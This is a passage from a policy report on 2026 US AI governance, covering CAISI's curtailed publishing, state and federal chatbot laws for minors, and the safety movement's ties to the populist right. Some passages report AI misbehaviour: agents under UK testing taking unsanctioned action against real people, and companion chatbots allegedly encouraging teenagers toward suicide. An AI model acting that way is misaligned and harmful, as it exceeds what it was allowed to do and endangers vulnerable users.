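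On June 9, a week after Trump's order on classified cyber tests, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. The administration had reportedly told the office to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

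Budd accepted the need to protect sensitive information and praised the NSA's expertise, but wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the agency. Budd argued that open findings helped American researchers and developers build better tests and, citing the DeepSeek evaluations, that they helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The letter did not mention catastrophic risk. It shows how useful the work on China had become, since that work let a Republican defend public testing as a way to compete.

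NIST continued to publish some of CAISI's work. It released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and the Kimi K3 results on July 23. NIST's online list of CAISI's work also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. Later entries include the practices for incident response and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much AI improves a person's ability to carry out a task, such as making a weapon. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027.

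ABC News's statement that the office "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. But every individual model evaluation on NIST's list for 2026 is of a Chinese model. This was already true before the reported order, so the list doesn't show how much the order changed. The White House may have held back reports that CAISI completed on American models, or CAISI may have written few that it meant to publish. In August members of Congress began asking why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped appearing.

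### The House bill and the Senate's funding plan

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to give CAISI a basis in law. The bill would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for 2026.

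Obernolte called the bill's funding "insufficient" for the work it would give the office and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. A second amendment would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the office could hire. Obernolte withdrew both, saying that the right numbers would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Safety groups faced a familiar trade-off, since a small, unanimous bill had a better chance of passing but could leave the office too weak to do its job.

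The vote cleared the bill for possible action by the full House. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wrote a broader draft that would authorize CAISI and override many state AI laws. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a separate testing program in the Energy Department.

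Even if the House bill became law, the office would need a yearly appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $81 billion for the departments and agencies it covers and expressed support for AI research at NIST. That general support does not set aside money for CAISI, and a committee recommendation provides no money until Congress enacts a spending bill.

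ABC News estimates that the UK AI Security Institute receives roughly $80 million a year, about eight times as much as CAISI. Obernolte's original figure would raise CAISI's budget to about a quarter of the British institute's, while the withdrawn amendment would have raised it above the British level. The limit on expert hiring also matters because testing requires people who could earn far more at the companies whose models they examine, and CAISI has already lost staff. OpenAI joined the calls for more money in 2026, so the office still had the industry support it had before the election.

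### What the office can still do

The defense worked by the simplest measure, since the office still exists. The administration could have closed it and had a political reason to do so, because it was created under Biden and had "safety" in its name. Instead, the AI Action Plan gave it more work.

CAISI can also still test advanced models quickly. The Kimi K3 results came out a week after that model's release. For comparison, the testers ran American closed models, whose weights are private, with some of the safeguards turned off. The public cannot do this, so the tests are good evidence that developers still cooperated. But a company that expected a bad result could refuse to take part. According to the letter from Senator Budd's office, the June order also assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set the threshold for the government's new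 cyber review.

Publication is the weakest part of CAISI's record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of frontier-model tests. The UK institute has even published an account of an accident in its own work, in which AI agents under test took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. CAISI publishes methods and detailed findings on Chinese models, but American models appear in its 2026 evaluations mainly as a standard of comparison. A customer, state legislator or safety group that wants to know whether a new American model is dangerous learns little from what CAISI publishes. This is a serious loss for groups that hoped government testing would put pressure on developers, because unpublished findings can influence a company only if officials choose to act on them.

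### The move toward the White House

On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary industry accord on safety. Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). An accompanying executive order told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its tasks barely changed. The opening items on the center's June 2025 task list, as reproduced by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, closely match those on NIST's current page.

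A change in who directed the staff mattered more. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the office. By November the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press.

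Supporters of the move argue that testers are more useful when they work near the people who make decisions. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. If a test revealed an urgent danger, reporting directly to the president's advisers could save time. Some also hope that a more prominent office would receive more money, although Congress would still have to appropriate it.

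Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the administration or the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this work. The September accord makes the concern more pressing. Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not explained how it will check whether they keep their promises. If CAISI did the checking, it would be judging the success of a policy run by the officials it reports to.

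The critics have the stronger case on publication, since the reported order to stop came from the White House while the Commerce Department still managed the office. But this also means keeping CAISI inside the department would not be enough to protect it. Obernolte's bill could help if Congress added a duty to publish and clear limits on political review, since a larger budget alone would still let the White House decide which results the public sees.

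## Arguing from harm to children

Federal testing of American models stayed voluntary, but lawmakers were much more willing to impose binding duties on AI companies when children were at risk. In 2026 a U.S. Senate committee voted 22 to 0 for a ban on AI companions for minors, and California's Senate passed a chatbot safety bill 39 to 0. Bereaved parents and child-safety organizations led this movement. AI safety groups had their own reasons to join because it offered them allies, a way to defend state laws, and a possible model for rules on frontier developers.

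Most of the new laws cover companion chatbots. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes these chatbots as systems that simulate an ongoing human relationship, remember past conversations and keep discussing the user's personal life.

### The cases and the Senate hearing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they treat the chatbot as a defective product and accuse the company of unsafe design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI answered that Adam had "misused" ChatGPT, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025).

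This was the first such suit against OpenAI, but Megan Garcia had already sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son Sewell died. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In September 2025 the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, also sued. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle both cases in January 2026 on secret terms, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). The settlements did not establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

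Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 16, 2025. Raine told senators that "a homework helper" had turned into "a suicide coach", Fortune (2025) reported. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* credits the Raine case with building momentum for AI legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a federal chatbot bill the month after the hearing, which is consistent with that claim.

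A survey suggested that the families' experience might matter to many others. Nearly a third of teenagers in the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that talking with an AI companion was at least as satisfying as talking with friends (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). This is evidence of attachment, not of harm, and it comes from a group that was campaigning for chatbot laws.

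### California's first law and the ballot measure

In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to maintain a protocol for dealing with suicidal content. Hours later he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. According to Government Technology, his main concern was the risk of a de facto ban. Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that the Raines and other parents had urged him to sign AB 1064.

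Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot initiative that included new bans on children's use of certain AI systems. OpenAI proposed a rival initiative that largely repeated existing law. Under both, the measure with more votes would prevail, according to CalMatters (2026). In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million on it, and Common Sense Media dropped its proposed ban on phones in schools and a clause that would have let families sue AI companies, according to a report carried by MEXC.

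Other advocates objected to these terms. Two California groups, CITED and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers that the measure covered only "severe harms" and so left out much emotional distress. If voters approved it, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it. KQED's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* quoted John Bennett of CITED as saying that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone, without its usual partners.

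The safety group Encode, the Center for Humane Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and more than twenty other organizations signed a letter asking OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, told Decrypt that the main demand was for OpenAI to withdraw.

### Adam's Law

The dispute moved to the legislature, which passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on August 31, 2026. The bill passed the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, published by Senator Padilla's office. OpenAI endorsed the bill the same day. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, O’Leary (2026) tied the endorsement to the company's work on the ballot measure.

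Newsom signed the bill on September 10. Starting in July 2027, a company must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits. It must also alert parents to a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Families can sue over some violations, a right that the merged ballot measure did not include.

Lawmakers weakened several provisions along the way, as the bill's successive versions on CalMatters show:

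| Provision | Earlier versions | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | Auditor sends each one to the attorney general within 90 days | Attorney general may request one "for cause" |
| Public information | Annual public report on the audits from 2028 | No annual report |
| General duty | Ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of listed harms to minors | No such general duty; separate duties remain |
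| Families' lawsuits | Punitive damages expressly available | Suits for "actual harm", with no express mention of punitive damages |

Some of the narrowing came on the Friday before the final vote. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the changes.

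### The GUARD Act and the count of states

Hawley's federal bill, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves or engage in sexually explicit conduct with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026, in front of parents whose children had died, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill appears to have gone no further. By mid-September, Congress had almost no time left to act on AI before the midterm elections (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

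The states moved faster. By September 2026, twelve had companion-chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* also lists two new laws in Tennessee, which would bring the number of states to thirteen.

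New York added a stricter law on October 28, banning twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for users under 18. Bills in other states often failed to pass. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year, and by late June more than half of the bills on Public Citizen's list had died.

### Allies for frontier safety

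The best evidence that child safety brings allies to AI safety is that some of the same people work on both. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, backed the GUARD Act together and also proposed the testing program in the Energy Department. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

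Encode works on both child safety and catastrophic risk from AI. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer there, worked on SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Arguing against federal preemption, he asked The New Republic whether America needed to beat China in "the race to addict our kids". He was turning the usual argument about competition with China against Meta, which was lobbying to block state laws.

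None of this shows that teenagers' deaths led anyone to support frontier safety. Hawley and Blumenthal could have reached both positions because they distrust technology companies in general. Most of the documented help also went from Encode to the child-safety campaign, and there is little evidence that child-safety groups lobbied for frontier bills in return.

The two causes are substantively linked. When a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, its developer has failed to make it behave as intended, and the same failure could be far more dangerous in a more capable system. But a companion chatbot may also do harm because its developer designed it to keep users talking, a problem that better control over the model would not fix.

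### The political cost of preemption

Child safety gives members of Congress a concrete reason to vote against overriding state law, because a blanket measure would remove protections that parents had fought for. The Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium in July 2025, before the Raine family sued, so their case cannot explain that vote. The child safety exemption in Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is better evidence of the issue's influence. According to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, nearly every state chatbot bill focuses on minors, so the exemption left alone one of the busiest areas of state AI law, apparently because Trump thought a fight over it was not worth having.

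This protection may not extend to frontier safety. Once Congress exempts child-safety laws, a member can vote to override all the others without appearing to abandon children, and child-safety groups would have less reason to oppose the bill. Safety groups can reply that children are also protected by general consumer and liability law, so families would still lose some protection under a narrow carve-out. CITED and Tech Oversight California made a similar argument against the ballot measure, which they said would exempt AI companies from existing California protections. The argument is a good one for staying in the coalition, but it would be much weaker if Congress wrote a broad carve-out.

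State chatbot laws can even help the case for preemption. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) warned that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. MultiState instead saw the states moving toward a consensus, with every enacted law requiring a response to suicidal users. Tobey and colleagues found that the laws share common themes but differ significantly in which products they cover and what companies must do.

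### Precedents for testing and liability

Adam's Law is the clearest precedent for mandatory testing. It requires a risk assessment before release and an outside audit, both of which safety groups want for frontier models. The day before Newsom signed it, he signed laws directing California to write rules for independent evaluators of AI models' safety risks and to create a registry of AI auditors (Associated Press, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). But there is no evidence that legislators took the idea of audits from child safety. SB 1047, the frontier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had already proposed third-party audits.

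There is little precedent outside California. Public Citizen lists proposals in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that would have required child safety plans, which resemble the published safety frameworks that frontier laws require. All failed, although Nebraska and Tennessee passed other chatbot bills. Most enacted laws also exempt products whose main purpose is not companionship, such as business software and virtual assistants. Some of these limits may result from company lobbying. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt key products.

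The evidence on liability is stronger. The Character.AI ruling gave other plaintiffs grounds to argue that chatbot output is not automatically protected speech, though it came from one judge early in the case, which then settled. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

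Hawley has applied the idea to frontier risk. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, he proposed making technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, a separate bill, would apply product-liability law to AI more generally. Liability would be harder to apply to a catastrophe than to a child's death, because the victims might never have used the product, a criminal might share the blame, and the damage could exceed what any company could pay.

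### Whether child safety crowds out frontier risk

Legislators have limited time, and chatbot harm is easier to explain than loss of control. A lawmaker can pass a chatbot bill, claim to have dealt with AI and move on. Opponents have also cited present harms when arguing against frontier laws. In 2024 eight California members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, partly because they thought it was "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as discrimination and deepfakes. The bill's sponsor called this "bad-faith whataboutism".

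In California and New York, at least, attention to children did not prevent action on catastrophic risk. California is the best example. It enacted SB 53 and SB 243 in the same year, and then its laws on AI auditors and Adam's Law in the same week. New York has also passed both a frontier law and chatbot laws.

Both states have unusually active legislatures, however, so their experience may not carry over to places that take up only one or two AI bills a year. In Nebraska and Tennessee, legislators passed narrower bills instead of the failed plans, which is consistent with crowding out, but they could equally have rejected the plans on their merits. Congress had enacted neither a chatbot law nor a frontier law by autumn 2026, so it offers no useful test.

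### Age checks, privacy and speech

Rules for minors require companies to know which users are minors. According to Medill, the GUARD Act would require all chatbots to verify every user's age, so adults would also have to prove theirs. Civil-liberties and privacy advocates called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has also opposed a rival federal bill, the CHATBOT Act. Mullin (2026) objected in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill would impose a single approach on all parents. Ambrose argued for parental controls and targeted safeguards instead of age verification and blanket bans.

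State legislators have tried to make age checks less intrusive. In California, the operating system or app store gives the chatbot company the user's age range, so the company does not need to collect an identity document. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York requires companies to offer at least one method that does not use government identification and to delete the age data afterwards. Some states apply their safeguards to everyone, which avoids the need for age checks but also restricts adults. These designs answer the privacy objection better than the speech objection, since minors can still lose access to lawful and useful conversations.

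Part of the problem is that a federal bill based on universal age checks could divide Encode from a coalition partner, the privacy organization that signed the ballot letter with it.

### What child-safety groups say about the alliance

Child-safety advocates could reasonably resent AI safety organizations that valued their cause mainly as a means to another goal, but none of the leading groups appears to have made that complaint publicly. The complaint on record is Bennett's criticism of Common Sense Media for bargaining alone with OpenAI. In that dispute, Encode sided with the groups that wanted stronger protection for children, which is some evidence that its commitment to children's safety was real.

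The groups' statements are mostly about children and the companies, with little about catastrophic risk. The Raines called Adam's Law "a serious and much needed step forward" for companion-chatbot safety. Jim Steyer, who founded Common Sense Media, said he wanted protections that would let the public trust AI platforms and "the big frontier labs", according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. A safety group that wants to stop those labs from building more dangerous systems could support the same chatbot law, but it would disagree with Steyer if good protections for children made the public more willing to let the labs build those systems.

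## Working with the populist right

Hawley's campaign against AI companions was part of a wider revolt among Republicans. The populist right consists of Republican politicians, media figures and groups who distrust large technology companies and put family, work and state authority before deregulation. Many of them opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that their party's leaders had put into the 2025 budget bill. Safety groups needed allies a Republican White House might listen to, and these Republicans already disliked the companies the groups hoped to regulate.

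### What the allies want

Hawley speaks mainly for workers. He has called AI "against the working man, his liberty and his worth", a statement that Toscano and Stone later tested on voters in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The testing bill he wrote with Blumenthal has also brought him closer than most of the others to the safety groups' agenda. By May 2026, Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, had spent more than a year warning listeners of his *War Room* podcast about job losses, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

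For others, the main issue is state authority. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, voted for the budget bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, which she later called a violation of state rights. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their powers to protect citizens. Texas state senator Angela Paxton objected that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes her as still wanting Texas to be a "light touch" state.

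Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes federal preemption and tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights", according to POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026). He also backed a bill to protect consumers from electricity price increases caused by data centers, Fortune (2026) reported. In Utah, the White House opposed a safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative.

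The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, bases its arguments on the welfare of families. Its senior fellow Michael Toscano said that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had interests "fundamentally misaligned with the base". *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that Toscano wanted Trump to hear from religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement instead.

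Religious leaders disagree about AI. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" rather than slowing. Joe Allen, a writer who worked on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake.

| Concern | Populist right | Safety groups | Where they agree | Where they part |
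|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI will replace workers and enrich an elite | Catastrophe is a greater worry than job loss | Government should track job losses | An AI under full human control could still replace workers |
| Family | Chatbots harm children and weaken families | Harmful chatbots show how poorly developers control their models | Chatbot makers should have safety duties | Rules for children may leave frontier risks untouched |
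| Faith | God gave humans a place that no machine should take | Superhuman AI could escape human control | Companies should not rush to build it | Some safety groups would accept it if developers proved it safe |
| State authority | States should govern themselves | States have passed binding rules while Congress has not | Congress should not block state laws and put nothing in their place | Safety groups also want strong federal rules |
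| Large technology companies | They silence conservatives and buy influence | Competition pushes them to take risks | They should not police themselves | Safety groups sometimes work with AI companies, and a major donor has invested in one |

The difference over faith could matter a great deal later. If a developer showed convincingly that it could control a superhuman system, that would answer much of the safety groups' objection but not Allen's. Allen also doubts the predictions of human extinction, though he thought them persuasive enough to build a movement on.

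### How the two sides met

Former Republican staff and organizers made many of the introductions. The Future of Life Institute had Van Beek, the former Thune adviser. Brendan Steinhauser, the chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, once organized for the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, work with both parties.

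In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 political, religious and labor leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. None of them knew beforehand who else was coming, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026). A shared declaration on AI policy followed. Its supporters included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Senator Bernie Sanders, labor unions and a conservative think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that these new allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

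The Center for AI Safety helped create Humans First, which later became the main conservative group campaigning for AI regulation.

### What Republican voters tell pollsters

Most polls on the subject have a sponsor with a stake in the results. The Institute for Family Studies, which has warned publicly against preemption, ran *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* with the polling firm YouGov. Common Sense Media published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* during the moratorium fight. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) paid for a *National Tracking Poll* (2026) of Republicans, and the AI Policy Institute, a group that studies opinion on AI risks, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). On the other side, the technology industry association TechNet commissioned a *National Tracking Poll* (2025). POLITICO's poll is the only one in the table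 from a news outlet.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,022 voters | A ten-year block on state AI rules, in the budget bill | Republicans: 31% support, 50% oppose |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | About 1,000 voters | A provision in a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | Trump voters: 25% support, 43% oppose, 32% unsure |
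| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | All voters: 71% national, 29% states |
| POLITICO, May 2026 | People who voted for Trump in 2024 | Who should set AI rules | 59% federal government, 24% states |
| ARI, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Voluntary tests by companies, independent tests required by law, or no testing standards | 17% voluntary, 71% required, 12% none |
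| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, about 339 of them Republicans | What states may do about AI | Republicans: 47% act until Congress does, 20% set their own rules indefinitely, 20% nothing |

The wording of a poll question on preemption can reverse the result. Trump voters oppose a measure to "block states", yet by more than two to one they would rather have the federal government set the rules. These answers are compatible, because a person can want national rules without wanting to stop states from regulating before those rules exist. The AI Policy Institute offered that middle position in its poll, and it was the most popular choice among Republicans. TechNet's question left it out and gave no option for the undecided.

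Mentioning children also increases Republican opposition to Congress blocking the states. In Common Sense Media's poll, 50 percent of Republicans opposed it when asked the plain question, and 68 percent did when told that a ban could roll back protections for children.

Sponsors can also mislead when they summarize their polls. TechNet reported that 68 percent of voters thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. The question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a state to write.

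Support for testing and safety rules is much steadier. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republican support ranged from 61 percent for government-led safety standards to 77 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Kahn reported a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to test models before release. POLITICO, which had no policy to promote, found that only 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the government to leave AI to the market.

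The exact size of the majority is less certain. Before asking about required tests, ARI asked respondents about terrorists using AI and told them that Trump was considering government tests and had called for safeguards. It had also asked them to choose between Sacks's call to "let the private sector cook" and Treasury Secretary Bessent's promise to keep things safe. Another question offered a review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, or "neither". Unsurprisingly, 91 percent chose one of the first two, since the question did not offer a lighter rule.

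### Conservatives who want fewer rules

Many conservatives reject the alliance and think the populists are wrong about both the economy and the Constitution. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, argued that Congress has a responsibility to keep states from putting up barriers to interstate trade. On this view, a state that regulates a model sold across the country is also governing other states' citizens. Thierer wanted Congress to act promptly to avoid a "regulatory cacophony" that would chill competition and investment.

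This is a serious answer to the argument from state authority, because conservatives value a national market as well as local self-government. It applies better to rules on how companies train models than to rules on how a local school or employer uses them. It also does not settle what the national rule should be, so a conservative could accept Thierer's argument and still want Congress to require safety tests.

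Sacks, by contrast, wants the United States to remove "red tape" so that its companies win against China. When Toscano and Stone showed voters his statement without naming him, 35 percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed. Hawley's statement about the working man did better, with 44 percent agreeing. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment," although few people would object to such a mild statement.

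Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, takes a position between the two camps. He told POLITICO that Republican voters were not "buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome" but did not want to shut AI down either.

### The letter of May 2026

Humans First began with conversations in 2025 between Allen and two leaders of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organization in California in January 2026, and that the center gave it a start-up loan. They planned a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing. When members of the Center for AI Safety asked who could lead the right wing, Steinhauser recommended Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol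 on January 6, 2021.

The group launched in March. A month later it became a purely conservative organization with Kremer as its chair. She said that left and right spoke too differently to work in one organization. Transformer's reporting suggests that attacks from conservatives close to Trump also contributed significantly to the change. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left.

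On May 15, Humans First sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures. The signatories included Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser, Van Beek and Toscano, according to The Decoder, and around three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. They compared powerful AI to aircraft and nuclear systems and asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before companies deployed dangerous models. They also praised Trump's leadership and blamed unnamed "elites" for experimenting on the public.

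The White House was already preparing its order on voluntary reviews of new models. Before Trump dropped the draft on May 21, Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each called him to object, according to Kahn. Sacks reportedly warned that a later administration could easily make the reviews mandatory. The letter had asked for mandatory reviews a few days earlier, which may have made his warning more believable.

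The order Trump signed on June 2 kept the reviews voluntary, so the letter did not achieve its main demand. The letter may have helped revive the order after May 21, but no participant has described it as the reason. The Alliance for Secure AI then asked Congress to make the reviews mandatory, according to California Insider.

### The charge of manufactured support

Long before the letter, in November 2025, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced his $1 billion figure for this funding to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She attributes the money to donors in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, replied that it supports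 "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about AI.

The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, put the total higher, at $5.9 billion over six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). That figure includes money for left-of-center political causes and general grantmaking, while Weiss-Blatt's includes money for studying AI risk. Neither figure shows how much went to conservative groups.

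The evidence on Humans First is more specific:

- **The loan:** Kremer said in the summer of 2026 that the group had not yet repaid the Center for AI Safety, and would not give the amount.
- **The lender's donors:** Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic.
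- **Other donors:** Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had any. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, as it disclosed.

Kremer answered that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years and that Humans First was already separate when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner. This may be literally true, but a loan from a center that Moskovitz's money had helped build is still indirect support. By Steinhauser's account, people at the center were also looking for someone to lead the group's conservatives, which makes the separation look less complete.

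Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, concluded that the safety movement had put a conservative "wrapper" on an existing product. Yet even The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* allowed that Bannon's and Beck's views might be genuine and claimed that the organizers had "harvested" them, which is a fair description of much political organizing. Donors linked to effective altruism helped pay for the organization but can hardly have created the opinions behind it, since Hawley, Greene and the governors had fought the moratorium before Humans First existed, and POLITICO's independent poll found the same wish for rules. Humans First could answer much of the remaining criticism by publishing the size of the loan and the names of its large donors.

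### How the alliance could break

The alliance is weakest when Trump takes a side. POLITICO found that 54 percent of Trump voters who do not identify with his MAGA movement put safety ahead of speed, even if China advanced faster. MAGA voters split evenly, 42 percent to 42 percent. Humans First recruits from the more loyal MAGA group, and its leaders have been careful to attack companies and advisers instead of the president. This lets supporters oppose Trump's policy while staying loyal to him, but that may not last if he directly asks them to stop. Ehrett (2026) argued in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that social conservatives had already lost to the technology companies within Trump's coalition.

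There is some evidence that the populist right can act independently of Trump on AI. In December 2025, hard-right podcasters who rarely criticize Trump turned on his adviser David Sacks over the planned executive order against state AI laws, according to an article shared by the Institute for Family Studies. Republican senators had also voted down a proposed moratorium on such laws. Trump's supporters seem to find it easier to resist his policies when they can blame an adviser or protect their own state.

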